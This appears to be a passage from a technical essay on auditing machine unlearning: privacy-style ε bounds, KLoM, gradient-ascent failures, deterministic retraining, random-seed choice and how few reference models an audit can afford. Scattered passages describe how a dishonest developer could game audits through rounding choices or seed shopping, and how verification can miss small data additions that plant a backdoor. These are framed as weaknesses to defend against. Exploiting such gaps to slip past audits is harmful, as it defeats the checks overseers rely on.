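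Error rates of zero cause a further problem. If a rule made no mistakes, the organisers recorded an infinite ε, which no finite number of models can establish. If only one of the two rates was zero, they discarded the rule, assuming that more models would have revealed some mistakes. But a rule that flags half of the unlearned models and none of the retrained ones is strong evidence of a remaining trace. A slightly different threshold often recovers most of this evidence, but not always.

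Calculating a lower bound on ε is safer. In one of their tests, Sarmasarkar and colleagues replace both error rates with the upper ends of their Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are standard confidence intervals for a proportion. In the example with 20 models of each kind, the upper ends of the 95 per cent intervals are 25 and 44 per cent, so the auditor can only conclude that ε is at least 0.8. With 1,000 models of each kind and the same error rates, the bound would be 2.5.

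The same calculation shows what an auditor can conclude from a rule that makes no mistakes:

| Models on each side | Lower bound on ε with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,024 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

Demonstrating an ε of 50 in this way would take about 2 × 10²² models on each side. Sarmasarkar and colleagues reached this limit in a test on very simple models. They could replace training runs with draws from fitted bell curves, which took little compute, but even with 200,000 draws the bound levelled off at about 10.2.

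The bound is valid only if the auditor chooses the rule on one set of models and measures its error rates on another. Otherwise the rule may rely on chance patterns in the first set. When the competition organisers checked this with new models, the unlearning looked somewhat better, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

### KLoM compares whole distributions

An auditor can also compare the two groups of outputs without looking for a rule that separates them. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, propose a measure called KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins". The margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct answer over the others. For each example, they collect the margins of 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models and sort them into 20 bins. If p_k is the share of retrained models in bin k and q_k the share of unlearned ones, then

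KLoM = Σₖ p_k · ln(p_k/q_k)

This is the usual KL divergence with natural logarithms, and zero means no difference. If the retrained models split equally between two bins and the unlearned models split 90 to 10, the result is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The formula fails when a bin is empty for only one group, so Georgiev and colleagues give the empty bin a share of 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12.

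They calculate KLoM for forgotten, retained and unseen examples, and report the 95th percentile for each group. Including the retained and unseen examples guards against methods that ruin the model. U-LiRA, an earlier test, checks whether unlearned models treat forgotten examples like unseen ones, so a model that answers at random would pass. That model would do badly on KLoM, which compares it with retrained models that do not answer at random.

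Computing KLoM takes fewer models than estimating ε, but KLoM can miss occasional failures. Suppose that an unlearning method matches retraining perfectly in 95 per cent of runs, but in the other 5 per cent it leaves the record fully memorised, with margins that no retrained model has. The formula weights each bin by the share of retrained models in it, so the failures contribute almost nothing. KLoM is then about ln(1/0.95), or 0.05, which looks excellent. But the true ε would be infinite, because unlearning sometimes produces models that retraining never does.

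With only 100 models in each group, the shares are also rough estimates, so even two groups of retrained models would rarely score exactly zero. An auditor should first calculate KLoM for such a pair to see how large a difference chance alone can produce.

### Why gradient ascent fails the test

Gradient ascent is a common unlearning method. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, used KLoM to test it on small image networks, alone and combined with ordinary training on the retain set. They tried many learning rates and durations on several forget sets. Most runs either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. For the forget set hardest to remove, they found no sign of unlearning at any setting.

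The combined method gave the best results on another forget set. It improved the score on the forgotten pictures without breaking the model, but removing 0.2 per cent of the data took about a quarter of the computation of full retraining.

Gradient ascent also seemed to work when the forget set contained just ten random pictures, but this required the right learning rate and stopping point, which the researchers could identify only by looking at KLoM. Computing KLoM requires retrained models, and a developer who already has those doesn't need unlearning. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer chose the settings, and should keep the reference models for the final test separate from any used for tuning.

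Georgiev and colleagues explain why it is difficult to know when to stop unlearning. The loss on a forgotten example should rise only to the level it would have in a retrained model. That level is unknown and differs between examples, and the examples reach it at different times. By the time the loss on one example reaches the right level, the loss on another may have risen too high.

For a randomly chosen forget set, the loss often shouldn't rise much at all. To a retrained model, the forgotten pictures are simply new pictures of the usual kind, so it should do about as well on them as on a test set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give the bound

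Pr(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ a) ≤ 2 · e^(−2na²)

for a retrained model and n forgotten examples. With 1,000 examples, the chance of a difference of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3 per cent. If retrained models get 90 per cent of new pictures right, an unlearned model that gets only 40 per cent of the forgotten ones right has failed to match them.

The forget set can also resemble the retained data so closely that gradient ascent damages both. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues illustrate this with 14 training examples at four positions:

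| Position | Label | Examples before deletion | Examples after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| B | Positive | 4 | 4 |
| C | Negative | 1 | 1 |
| D | Positive | 4 | 2 |

The model is too simple to classify all four positions correctly. After retraining, it misclassifies the single example at C and gets the other 11 right. With the combined method, the upward push from the two deleted examples at D exactly cancels the downward push from the two that remain, so the model learns as if D were empty. It classifies A, B and C correctly but misclassifies both remaining examples at D, getting 10 of the 12 right. Further training on the retained data may not fix this, because the model has reached a different low point of the loss.

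Both research groups worked with image classifiers that are tiny by current standards, so their numbers may not apply to language models. But knowing when to stop is a problem for models of any size.

### Evidence spread over many records

The competition's evaluation and KLoM both examine one forgotten example at a time, so they can miss differences that appear only across several examples. Suppose a forget set contains two photographs of the same person. Each retrained model gets exactly one of them right, with half of the models getting the first right and half the second. Half of the unlearned models get both right, and the other half get both wrong. Each photograph has a success rate of 50 per cent in both groups, so comparing one photograph at a time gives an ε of zero, even though someone who looks at both answers can tell whether each model was retrained or unlearned.

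Weak evidence about individual records can also add up to strong evidence about the deletion as a whole. If a certain output is 1.1 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, ε for that record may be only about 0.1. But if 100 records each have such an output and the outputs are independent, seeing all 100 is nearly 14,000 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

Comparing all the outputs at once is impractical because the number of possible combinations of outputs grows so fast that even thousands of models would cover very few of them. Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoid this problem by turning the audit into a guessing game with many questions per model.

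### Guessing which data a model has unlearned

Their auditor, published in July 2026, divides the data that might be deleted into m batches and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose half of the batches at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set and the chosen batches, then apply the unlearning method to the chosen batches.
3. Using only the unlearned model's outputs, guess which batches it was trained on. The auditor names equal numbers of batches as "in" and "out" and may leave out the doubtful ones.
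4. Count the correct guesses, and repeat the procedure with new random choices.

If unlearning works perfectly, the auditor can't distinguish a batch that the model has unlearned from one it was never trained on, and will be right about half the time. Accuracy above one half gives a lower bound on ε.

For the guesses, Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapt LiRA, a likelihood-ratio test for membership that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. The usual version trains some models with a record and some without it, and collects the logit of the correct answer from each. It fits a bell curve to each group and checks which curve better explains the logit of the model under test. In the unlearning version, the "in" group consists of models that trained on the record and then unlearned it. The score for a logit s is

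Λ = ln N(s; μ_in, σ_in) − ln N(s; μ_out, σ_out)

where N(s; μ, σ) is the height at s of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A positive score favours "in".

Suppose the "in" curve has a mean of 4, the "out" curve has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97 has a logit of about 3.5. At that point the "in" curve is about 2.6 times as high as the "out" curve, which favours "in". At a probability of 0.80, the "out" curve is about 25 times as high as the "in" curve. For a batch, the auditor adds up the scores of its records.

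The proof uses a model retrained on the retain set alone, but the auditor never has to train one. If every unlearned model's distribution is within ε of the retrained model's, then the distributions of any two unlearned models are within 2ε of each other, whichever batches they unlearned. The calculation therefore gives a bound on 2ε, which the auditor halves to get a bound on ε.

Many guesses per model are what make large bounds possible. If there are M equally likely ways to choose the batches, the chance of guessing the whole selection correctly is at most

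e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

With six batches, M is 20. If the auditor guesses correctly in all ten runs, the chance of a correct guess must be at least 0.74, because otherwise ten successes in a row would have a probability below 5 per cent. This gives a lower bound of 4.0 on 2ε. With 100 batches, M is about 10²⁹, and ten correct guesses in ten runs raise the bound to 67.9.

### Certified and uncertified methods

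Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested four methods that had no valid guarantee for the networks in question. They used 50 runs to fit the bell curves and ten to test the guesses. The models were a small image network trained on CIFAR-100 and a small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays. For the images, the forget set was either a random sample or consisted largely of classes that were missing from the retain set. The table shows the lower bounds on ε:

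| Method | CIFAR-100, random sample | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Alternating descent and ascent | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.2 to 14.4 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

Bounds above 50 or 60, which mean practically no protection, were common on the image data.

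The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would change without the forget set, then adds noise. Its proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and its bound was the highest of any method. Adding more noise lowered the bound from 142.5 to 28.5 and then to 0.2, but test accuracy fell from 51 to 42 and then 19 per cent. An auditor who sees a certificate should check whether its assumptions hold for the model being audited.

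Two methods with guarantees that do cover neural networks had very small bounds. The first limits the size of the weights and adds noise at each step for a while, then trains further on the retain set. Its bound was about zero, even with settings that guaranteed only an ε of 100,000. The second returns to an earlier checkpoint, continues training without the forget set and adds noise at the end. Its proof requires an unusual form of training that left the original image model only about 4 per cent accurate, so there was little to unlearn.

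This is a striking gap, but part of it comes from how the researchers ran the tests. They audited the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100 with 4,500 batches of one picture each, and the certified ones with six batches of 750. With six batches, even 100 perfect runs could not have produced a bound above about 3.2. The size of the batches matters a lot, as a further test of gradient ascent shows:

| Pictures per batch | Highest lower bound on ε for gradient ascent |
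|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 65.2 |
| 100 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 1.3 |

The method was the same throughout, so a low bound can mean that the auditor asked too few questions. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used large batches because the certified methods add so much noise that guesses about single pictures would be close to random. In these audits, they also used a stronger guessing method that considers all six batches together. Still, a bound near zero means only that this auditor found no violation. In a simple regression task with a guarantee of ε = 10, their best lower bound was 2.5.

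The main analysis also assumes that δ is zero, while the certified methods' guarantees allow a small positive δ. With thousands of batches, even a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ would make the calculation useless. A high bound would therefore be strong evidence against a certified method but would not strictly disprove its guarantee.

The auditor also knows the starting weights and the order of the data, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues hold both fixed in all runs. Variation between seeds therefore can't hide a trace of the deleted data, which helps explain the very high bounds. Gradient ascent and further training add no deliberate noise, so with the starting weights and data order fixed, the unlearned model depends almost entirely on which batches the auditor chose. Someone who doesn't know the seed would find it harder to guess what a model has unlearned, but these experiments don't measure how much harder.

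## Can fixing the random seed make the reference model unique?

Fixing the seed can give an auditor a single reference model, but only if the training software repeats every calculation exactly and the auditor has decided how to remove the data. That model is still one of many that the training recipe could have produced, and it may be unusual.

The proposal is to retrain without the forget set S, keep every random choice fixed, and call the result the counterfactual model. If r is all the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, the developer's model is θ(D, r) and the reference is θ(D∖S, r). Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if training is deterministic, retraining produces a single model instead of a distribution. In the earlier example with reference losses of 1.2, 1.8 and 2.6, the auditor would use the reference whose seed matches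 the audited model.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It treats training as an ordered plan that lists the examples, random seed and learning rate for each small batch, and deletes records by replaying the plan without them. The replay has to reproduce both the weights and the state of the optimizer (the part of the software that updates the weights). Many optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, so two models with equal weights but different averages can end up with different weights when training continues.

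### What repeatable training requires

Fixing the random seed does not make the reference model unique. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to training on the company's chips, distinguishes seeded runs, which add little overhead, from bitwise-deterministic runs, which produce the same bits every time. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), seeded reruns of one small language model still differed in loss by up to about 0.02, and rounding could even determine whether a less stable run stalled. Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns of a larger model also ended up far apart.

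To get identical bits, a developer has to control the order of additions in every operation and in the communication between GPUs. The instructions in vLLM's *Reproducibility* involve removing a fast software library, turning on deterministic modes in two other programs and fixing how GPUs combine their results.

On a single type of chip, developers can make training repeatable without slowing it much. In Summers and Dinneen's 2021 test, cuDNN's repeatable mode was about 15 per cent slower. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes deterministic operations for both pretraining and post-training with "minimal performance overhead". Repeatability also helps developers find faults. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare production training runs bit by bit to locate bugs that average loss figures would hide. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*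 (2026) extends exact repeatability to reinforcement learning when developers divide the work among chips in different ways.

Getting the same bits on different makes of chip costs much more. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model with 1.6 billion weights that they trained on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any step of its training on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and check that the result is identical. Besides fixing the order of additions, the researchers had to remove several other differences:

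- Some chips calculate a × b + c in one go and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition.
- Some chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero.
- A processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. The researchers used a generator that calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.
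- Ordinary software changes the order of the data when the number of GPUs changes. The researchers defined one fixed stream of data that doesn't depend on the hardware.

On the 48 GPUs used for training, this software processed 217,500 tokens a second. An optimised version in PyTorch, a widely used training program, processed 1,136,000, or 5.2 times as many. This comparison favours the repeatable version, which did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to save time. When both versions used 16-bit numbers, the PyTorch version was 8.8 times as fast. The actual run also calculated a digital fingerprint of its state after every step, which reduced its speed to 169,400 tokens a second.

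*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability for large models a "tractable engineering problem". That seems right when a developer repeats a run on its own chips, but few developers would accept a fivefold slowdown in a frontier training run so that outsiders can check it on other hardware.

### Repeating a run on another type of GPU

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), offers a less resource-intensive way for an auditor to repeat a developer's run on a different GPU. Both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Hardware differences usually affect only the last few bits, so rounding usually removes these differences.

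Occasionally, however, two GPUs produce values on either side of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to one decimal place, a value of 0.2499 on the developer's GPU becomes 0.2, while 0.2501 on the auditor's becomes 0.3, and the two runs begin to diverge. The developer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those decisions.

The auditor must not copy all of the developer's rounding directions. If the developer's GPU gives 0.2001 and the auditor's gives 0.1999, both should round to 0.2, the first down and the second up, so copying "down" would give the auditor 0.1. The method avoids this error by ignoring the direction unless the value is close to a boundary where rounding switches from one result to the next.

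Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tested this on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained a 50-layer ResNet from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, and in both cases every pair of GPU types produced identical weights. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step. With the procedure, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage was a bigger problem, because the compressed rounding log for the ResNet took about 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes over the 100 epochs.

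If the auditor's final weights don't match, the two parties can find where the runs first diverged by comparing saved checkpoints, halving the search range each time. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to recompute only the short stretch of training where the divergence began.

The rounding log also leaves the developer some choice. A developer who knows which GPU the auditor will use could find n values that may be rounded either way and choose among up to 2ⁿ models that would all pass the check. In the experiments, hardware differences changed the models much less than a new data order did, so this choice probably gives a dishonest developer less freedom than choosing a seed. The researchers leave open what such a developer could achieve.

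### There is more than one way to remove an example

Repeating the original run exactly shows what happened in it, but doesn't determine how the run without the forget set should proceed. Training examples are grouped into batches, so an auditor who removes one can leave a gap in its batch or move all later examples forward by one place.

Suppose that a model consists of one number w, which starts at 0, and that the loss on an example y is ½(w − y)². Training uses six examples in batches of two, in the order 8, 2, 4, 6, 0, 10, with a step size of 0.5. Each step then moves w halfway towards the average of the batch. The table shows what happens when the auditor removes the example 2:

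| Version | Batches | Final w |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | (8, 2), (4, 6), (0, 10) | 4.375 |
| Gap, averaging over the examples that remain | (8), (4, 6), (0, 10) | 4.75 |
| Gap, still dividing by two | (8), (4, 6), (0, 10) | 4.25 |
| Later examples move forward | (8, 4), (6, 0), (10) | 6.5 |

All three counterfactuals use the same starting value and keep the remaining examples in the same order, but removing the example raises the result in two of them and lowers it in the third. The two versions with a gap differ because averaging doubles the weight of the 8 once the other example in its batch is removed. *Unlearning at Scale* avoids this change by summing the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them, and includes this rule in its definition of the counterfactual.

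The choice is harder for language models. Donaghy and colleagues joined their documents into one long stream and cut it into windows of 4,097 tokens. If an auditor deletes a document and closes the gap, every later window starts at a different point in the text. The auditor could instead leave the document in place but exclude it from the loss. But in this model, a document can influence how the network processes later documents in the same window, so the excluded document would still affect training. To prevent this, the auditor would have to replace it with something else, and the choice of replacement would create another counterfactual.

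Shuffling again with the old seed doesn't solve the problem either, because the same seed can produce a completely different order when the list is one document shorter.

In the simple model above, the difference between the two gap versions halves with every step. In a neural network, small differences can grow instead, as they did in the single-bit experiment. Two reasonable ways of removing the same record could therefore produce reference models that differ about as much as models trained with different seeds.

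### The seed itself is arbitrary

Even if everyone agreed on how to remove the data, the counterfactual model would still depend on the random seed, which has nothing to do with the data. Donaghy and colleagues used seed 42, but seed 43 would have produced a different and equally correct model. "The model with seed 42" is also an incomplete description unless it names the random number generator, because different chips can draw different random numbers from the same seed.

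An audit against a unique reference can therefore reach a clear verdict that audits using most other seeds would contradict. For example, exactly repeating one of the unlearning tests by Lanyon and colleagues would confirm its result but not show whether that result was typical of other training seeds. Sharing a seed also didn't help much in the membership tests by Banaei and colleagues.

### What did an example do to this model?

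Fixing the randomness can still make sense if the question is about one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) defend this approach to data attribution in *MAGIC*, arguing that people often want to know how a training example affected the model they have, rather than its average effect on models trained with the same recipe.

They give each of the n training examples a weight, which is 1 if the example is included and 0 if it is removed. Let w be the list of these weights and f(w) the result the developer measures after training, such as the loss on a test question. For a prediction f̂(w), the average squared error over training runs is

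E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)]

A better attribution method can reduce the first term. The second comes from the randomness of training, and no method that uses only the data can remove it. Single-model data attribution, as Ilyas and Engstrom call it, fixes the starting weights, data order and all other random choices, which makes the second term zero and a perfect prediction possible.

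Their method, MAGIC, calculates how the result would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each example. It works backwards through the saved steps of the training run and adds up each example's effects, including those that pass through later steps. It then assumes that removing an example has the same effect per unit of weight as a tiny reduction:

f̂(w) = f(1, …, 1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ) · (wᵢ − 1)

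If the derivatives for two examples are 0.03 and −0.01, removing both should change the loss by −0.03 + 0.01, or −0.02. Under this definition, removing an example means setting its weight to 0, which leaves its place in the batch empty. All other examples keep their places and weights.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1 per cent subsets of the training data, retraining with the same random choices and comparing the predicted losses with the real ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The test favours MAGIC somewhat because earlier methods were designed to predict averages over many runs. Still, the results show that the effect of data removal on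 a single model can be highly predictable.

This seems to contradict the single-bit experiment, but MAGIC requires a "smooth" training procedure, in which small changes to the examples' weights have steady effects. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard procedures are not smooth. Developers can often modify them to be smooth, or train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The second approach fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive at the very beginning of training, but MAGIC then can't account for the data used in those early steps.

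The predictions also become less accurate as the share of removed data grows. Each test question takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, so the method is better suited to explaining a few answers than to auditing thousands.

### How does an example change the range of models?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues take the opposite position and treat the randomness as part of what attribution should explain. If μ_D is the distribution of models trained on dataset D, and m#μ_D is the resulting distribution of some measurement m, they define the distributional influence of an example z as

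DistInf(z) = Δ( m#μ_D ‖ m#μ_{D without z} )

Here Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. For measurements X with the example and Y without it, they suggest three:

- mean influence, E(X) − E(Y)
- variance influence, Var(Y) − Var(X)
- Wasserstein influence, which measures how far the values of one distribution have to move to turn it into the other

For two equally long lists of numbers, the Wasserstein measure sorts both lists, pairs the values in order and takes the square root of the average squared difference. Suppose that three training runs on all the data give measurements of 4, 5 and 6:

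| Data | Measurements | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without example A | 5, 6, 7 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without example B | 1, 5, 9 | 0 | +10 | 2.4 |

Example B affects the distribution as a whole more than example A does, but A affects the mean more. An auditor who looked only at averages would conclude that B had no influence.

The same thing happened in the researchers' curve-fitting task, where data point x₃₀ had the greatest influence on the mean but x₃₁ had the greatest Wasserstein influence. In a second experiment, the researchers looked for handwritten digits whose removal they predicted would reduce the variation between runs without changing the mean much, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

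They also suggest another reason attribution methods often fail to predict the effect of removing a single example. The methods may be accurate, but the effect is tiny compared with the variation between runs. If runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a shift of 0.1σ to be twice the standard error, an auditor needs 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

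Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid most of this retraining with a calculation similar to MAGIC's. They train several models on the full data, estimate how removing the example would change each one, and compare the original measurements with the predicted ones. On a dataset about concrete strength, the predicted distribution was closer than the original to that of retrained models. These experiments used small models. For large ones, the researchers recommend influence functions, an approximation that takes less computation.

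The two approaches are partly compatible. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds gives a perfect prediction of the average. Single-model predictions can't be recovered from that average, because it doesn't determine what happens to any one model.

Comparing models trained with the same seed can also give the opposite answer to comparing the distribution of behaviour across seeds. Suppose that, with a certain record in the data, seed 1 produces a model that refuses a dangerous request and seed 2 produces one that complies. Without the record, the seed 1 model complies and the seed 2 model refuses. The record changed the behaviour of both models but not the distribution. The same-seed answer is correct for a question about what happened in one training run. However, it is a poor reason to call the record dangerous, because removing any irrelevant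 record might have had the same effect. An auditor who uses a fixed seed should therefore also remove some unrelated records and see how often the behaviour changes.

### Committing to a seed in advance

A developer who can choose the seed after seeing the results can pick the reference model that suits it. Making the seed depend on the data is one way to limit this. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, do this in Proof-of-Training-Data, a protocol that lets a developer show an auditor which data went into a model.

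The developer hands over the training data, code and a series of checkpoints. A dishonest developer might invent a false history that ends in the same weights, for example by picking starting weights close to the final ones or arranging the data to push training in a certain direction. To prevent this, the protocol uses a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short string that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the input changes. The seed is

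s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings together and s_rand is a number that the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't design examples to suit a known order. Changing any example changes the order.

The auditor then checks whether the checkpoints fit the claimed data order. Models temporarily do better on data they have just seen, so each checkpoint should do better on the stretch of data that preceded it. Checking 1 per cent of the examples takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, plus the compute needed to retrain any suspicious stretches.

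This protocol makes a same-seed counterfactual harder to define. Removing one record changes the hash and therefore the seed, the starting weights and the order of all the remaining data. An auditor could reuse the old seed for the reference, but a developer following the protocol without that record would have used a different seed.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the model is typical. The number s_rand has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion seeds for the same dataset, and Choi and colleagues deliberately let developers experiment with several. If one run in 20 passes a safety test by luck, a developer who tries 20 seeds has a 64 per cent chance of finding one that passes, and the proof for that run would be valid. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that people with an interest in the outcome can choose, from many equally accurate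 models, one that gives the answer they want.

The protocol can also miss small additions to the data, which may be enough to plant a backdoor, and small direct changes to the weights. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data aren't known in advance. Replaying every step bit for bit, as Donaghy and colleagues propose, would expose an undeclared example in a step that someone checks. But this too verifies only the run that the developer released. Donaghy and colleagues' own final run followed earlier attempts that had become unstable, as is normal in development, and replaying the final run gives no information about the abandoned ones.

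### Why the law should consider distributions

Cooper and colleagues argue that lawyers should look beyond individual outcomes and error rates to the range of outcomes that a training procedure could have produced. In their example, a company trains a model to predict credit scores. If it repeated the training, each applicant would receive a range of scores, and the ranges of two applicants might overlap. Only some of the models would then tell the two applicants apart. Nobody can say which models are right, because there is no true credit score to compare them with.

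Fixing the seed would let the company reproduce an applicant's score exactly, but the score would still depend on which seed was chosen. An applicant who challenges a refusal could reasonably ask how many other runs would have approved the loan. Cooper and colleagues don't want this question to replace the usual examination of the decision itself. The applicant received one decision from one model, and the law still has to address its consequences.

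They also distinguish non-deterministic processes, in which the same inputs can produce different outputs, from stochastic ones, whose outputs probability theory can describe. The programmed random choices in training are stochastic because the developer knows how the software draws them. Variation from hardware and software may not follow any known probabilities, so calculations that treat it as ordinary chance may be wrong.

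If training is repeatable, so that the hardware adds no variation of its own, an auditor can draw many seeds at random and know exactly which sources of chance make the resulting models differ. Anyone who doubts a result can repeat the run that produced it.

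## What can an auditor do when few reference models can be trained?

An auditor with few reference models can detect large differences but not small ones. With only three, the auditor cannot show that a single model is unusual using a test that wrongly flags at most 5 per cent of ordinary models, unless they make assumptions about how results vary between runs. Substitutes that need less compute than full training runs help, but most of them leave out part of this variation. If the question is only whether particular data affected a model, the auditor can instead randomise the data within a single run, which needs no reference models.

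### What another run costs

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten language models with 7 billion weights, changing only the seed for the starting weights. Each run kept 256 A100 GPUs busy for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds:

256 × 50,000 × 4.3 s ≈ 15,300 GPU-hours

That is two and a half days on the whole cluster to train on 210 billion tokens. At the same rate, pretraining a model of this size on 4 trillion tokens, the number used for OLMo 2 1B, would take about 290,000 GPU-hours, and 19 such runs would take 5.5 million. By comparison, running all 13 of the study's benchmarks on one model took only 28 GPU-hours.

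These costs explain why most evidence about repeated pretraining comes from small models. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, puts the cost of 25 seeds at about 10 million dollars and reports a single training run for each model. The largest models in the later runs by van der Wal and colleagues had 410 million weights. Chang and colleagues went up to a billion, and cite the 7-billion-weight runs to show what larger models would cost.

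Single runs are still common in research on pretraining methods. *SPICE* (November 2026) reports one seed per configuration because its authors preferred to spend their compute on tuning. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (November 2026) calls repeated seeds uncommon in comparisons at its scale. Its main experiments used three seeds for models with up to 3.1 billion weights, but one setting was left with two after a run diverged.

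More test questions can't replace more runs. Madaan and colleagues conclude that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95 per cent confidence interval that a single model's score already has. But they compare a standard deviation with the half-width of an interval, which is 1.96 times the standard error. Dividing by 1.96 makes the figures comparable:

| Test | Number of questions | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Standard error from the choice of questions (points) |
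|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On the last three tests, the seed added more uncertainty than the choice of questions did, though only slightly more on TriviaQA. All ten runs used the same data order, so the full variation between runs may be larger.

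### What three references can show

Suppose that the audited model is an ordinary draw from the same distribution as n reference models. Each of the n + 1 models is then equally likely to have the lowest loss on a deleted record. Statisticians call such models exchangeable. An auditor who flags the audited model whenever its loss is below that of every reference will be wrong with probability

p = 1/(n + 1)

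This is the smallest p-value a rank test can give, however low the loss is. With three references it is 25 per cent, and reaching 5 per cent takes 19. An auditor who also wants to flag unusually high losses needs 39. Testing many records requires even more references. To keep the total error rate for 20 records at 5 per cent, the auditor can test each at 0.25 per cent, which takes 399 references.

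Assuming that results follow a bell curve reduces these numbers. If the references have a mean of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, a new model from the same recipe has a 95 per cent chance of falling within

x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's own variation, and the 1/n for the error in the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, to account for s being an estimate.

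| References (n) | Smallest p-value of a one-sided rank test | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | x̄ ± 15.6s |
| 3 | 25% | x̄ ± 5.0s |
| 5 | 17% | x̄ ± 3.0s |
| 10 | 9% | x̄ ± 2.4s |
| 20 | 4.8% | x̄ ± 2.1s |

Going from two reference models to three narrows the interval far more than any later addition. After ten, further runs barely narrow it, although they help the auditor check whether the bell curve is a reasonable assumption.

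In the invented example at the beginning, the three retrained models had losses of 1.2, 1.8 and 2.6 on the deleted record. Their mean is 1.87 and their standard deviation 0.70, so the interval runs from −1.6 to 5.4. That includes zero, the lowest possible loss, so even a model that recited the record perfectly would pass. If the auditor assumes instead that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, the interval runs from 0.26 to 12, and a model with a loss of 0.2 would fail. With so few references, the verdict can depend on an assumption that the auditor has too little data to test.

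The assumption is sometimes badly wrong. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of an ordinary recipe for a small language model. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 (perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better). The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. An auditor whose three references happened to be successful runs, with perplexities of 19.0, 19.35 and 19.7, would calculate an interval from 17.6 to 21.1, which excludes all three failed runs from the same recipe. The rank test remains valid here because it requires only exchangeability.

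Claims about a training method need fewer runs than claims about one released model, because the auditor can repeat both sides of the comparison. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a model with half a billion weights, using three seeds for each. On all four measures, the worst model from the new method beat the best from the old one. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six models rank highest, so a one-sided rank test gives a p-value of 5 per cent, and a two-sided one gives 10 per cent. The paper's t-test, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, gave p-values between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent. The difference between the methods was 7 to 12 times the standard deviation between seeds, so the conclusion is convincing on either test, but the very small p-values depend heavily on the bell-curve assumption.

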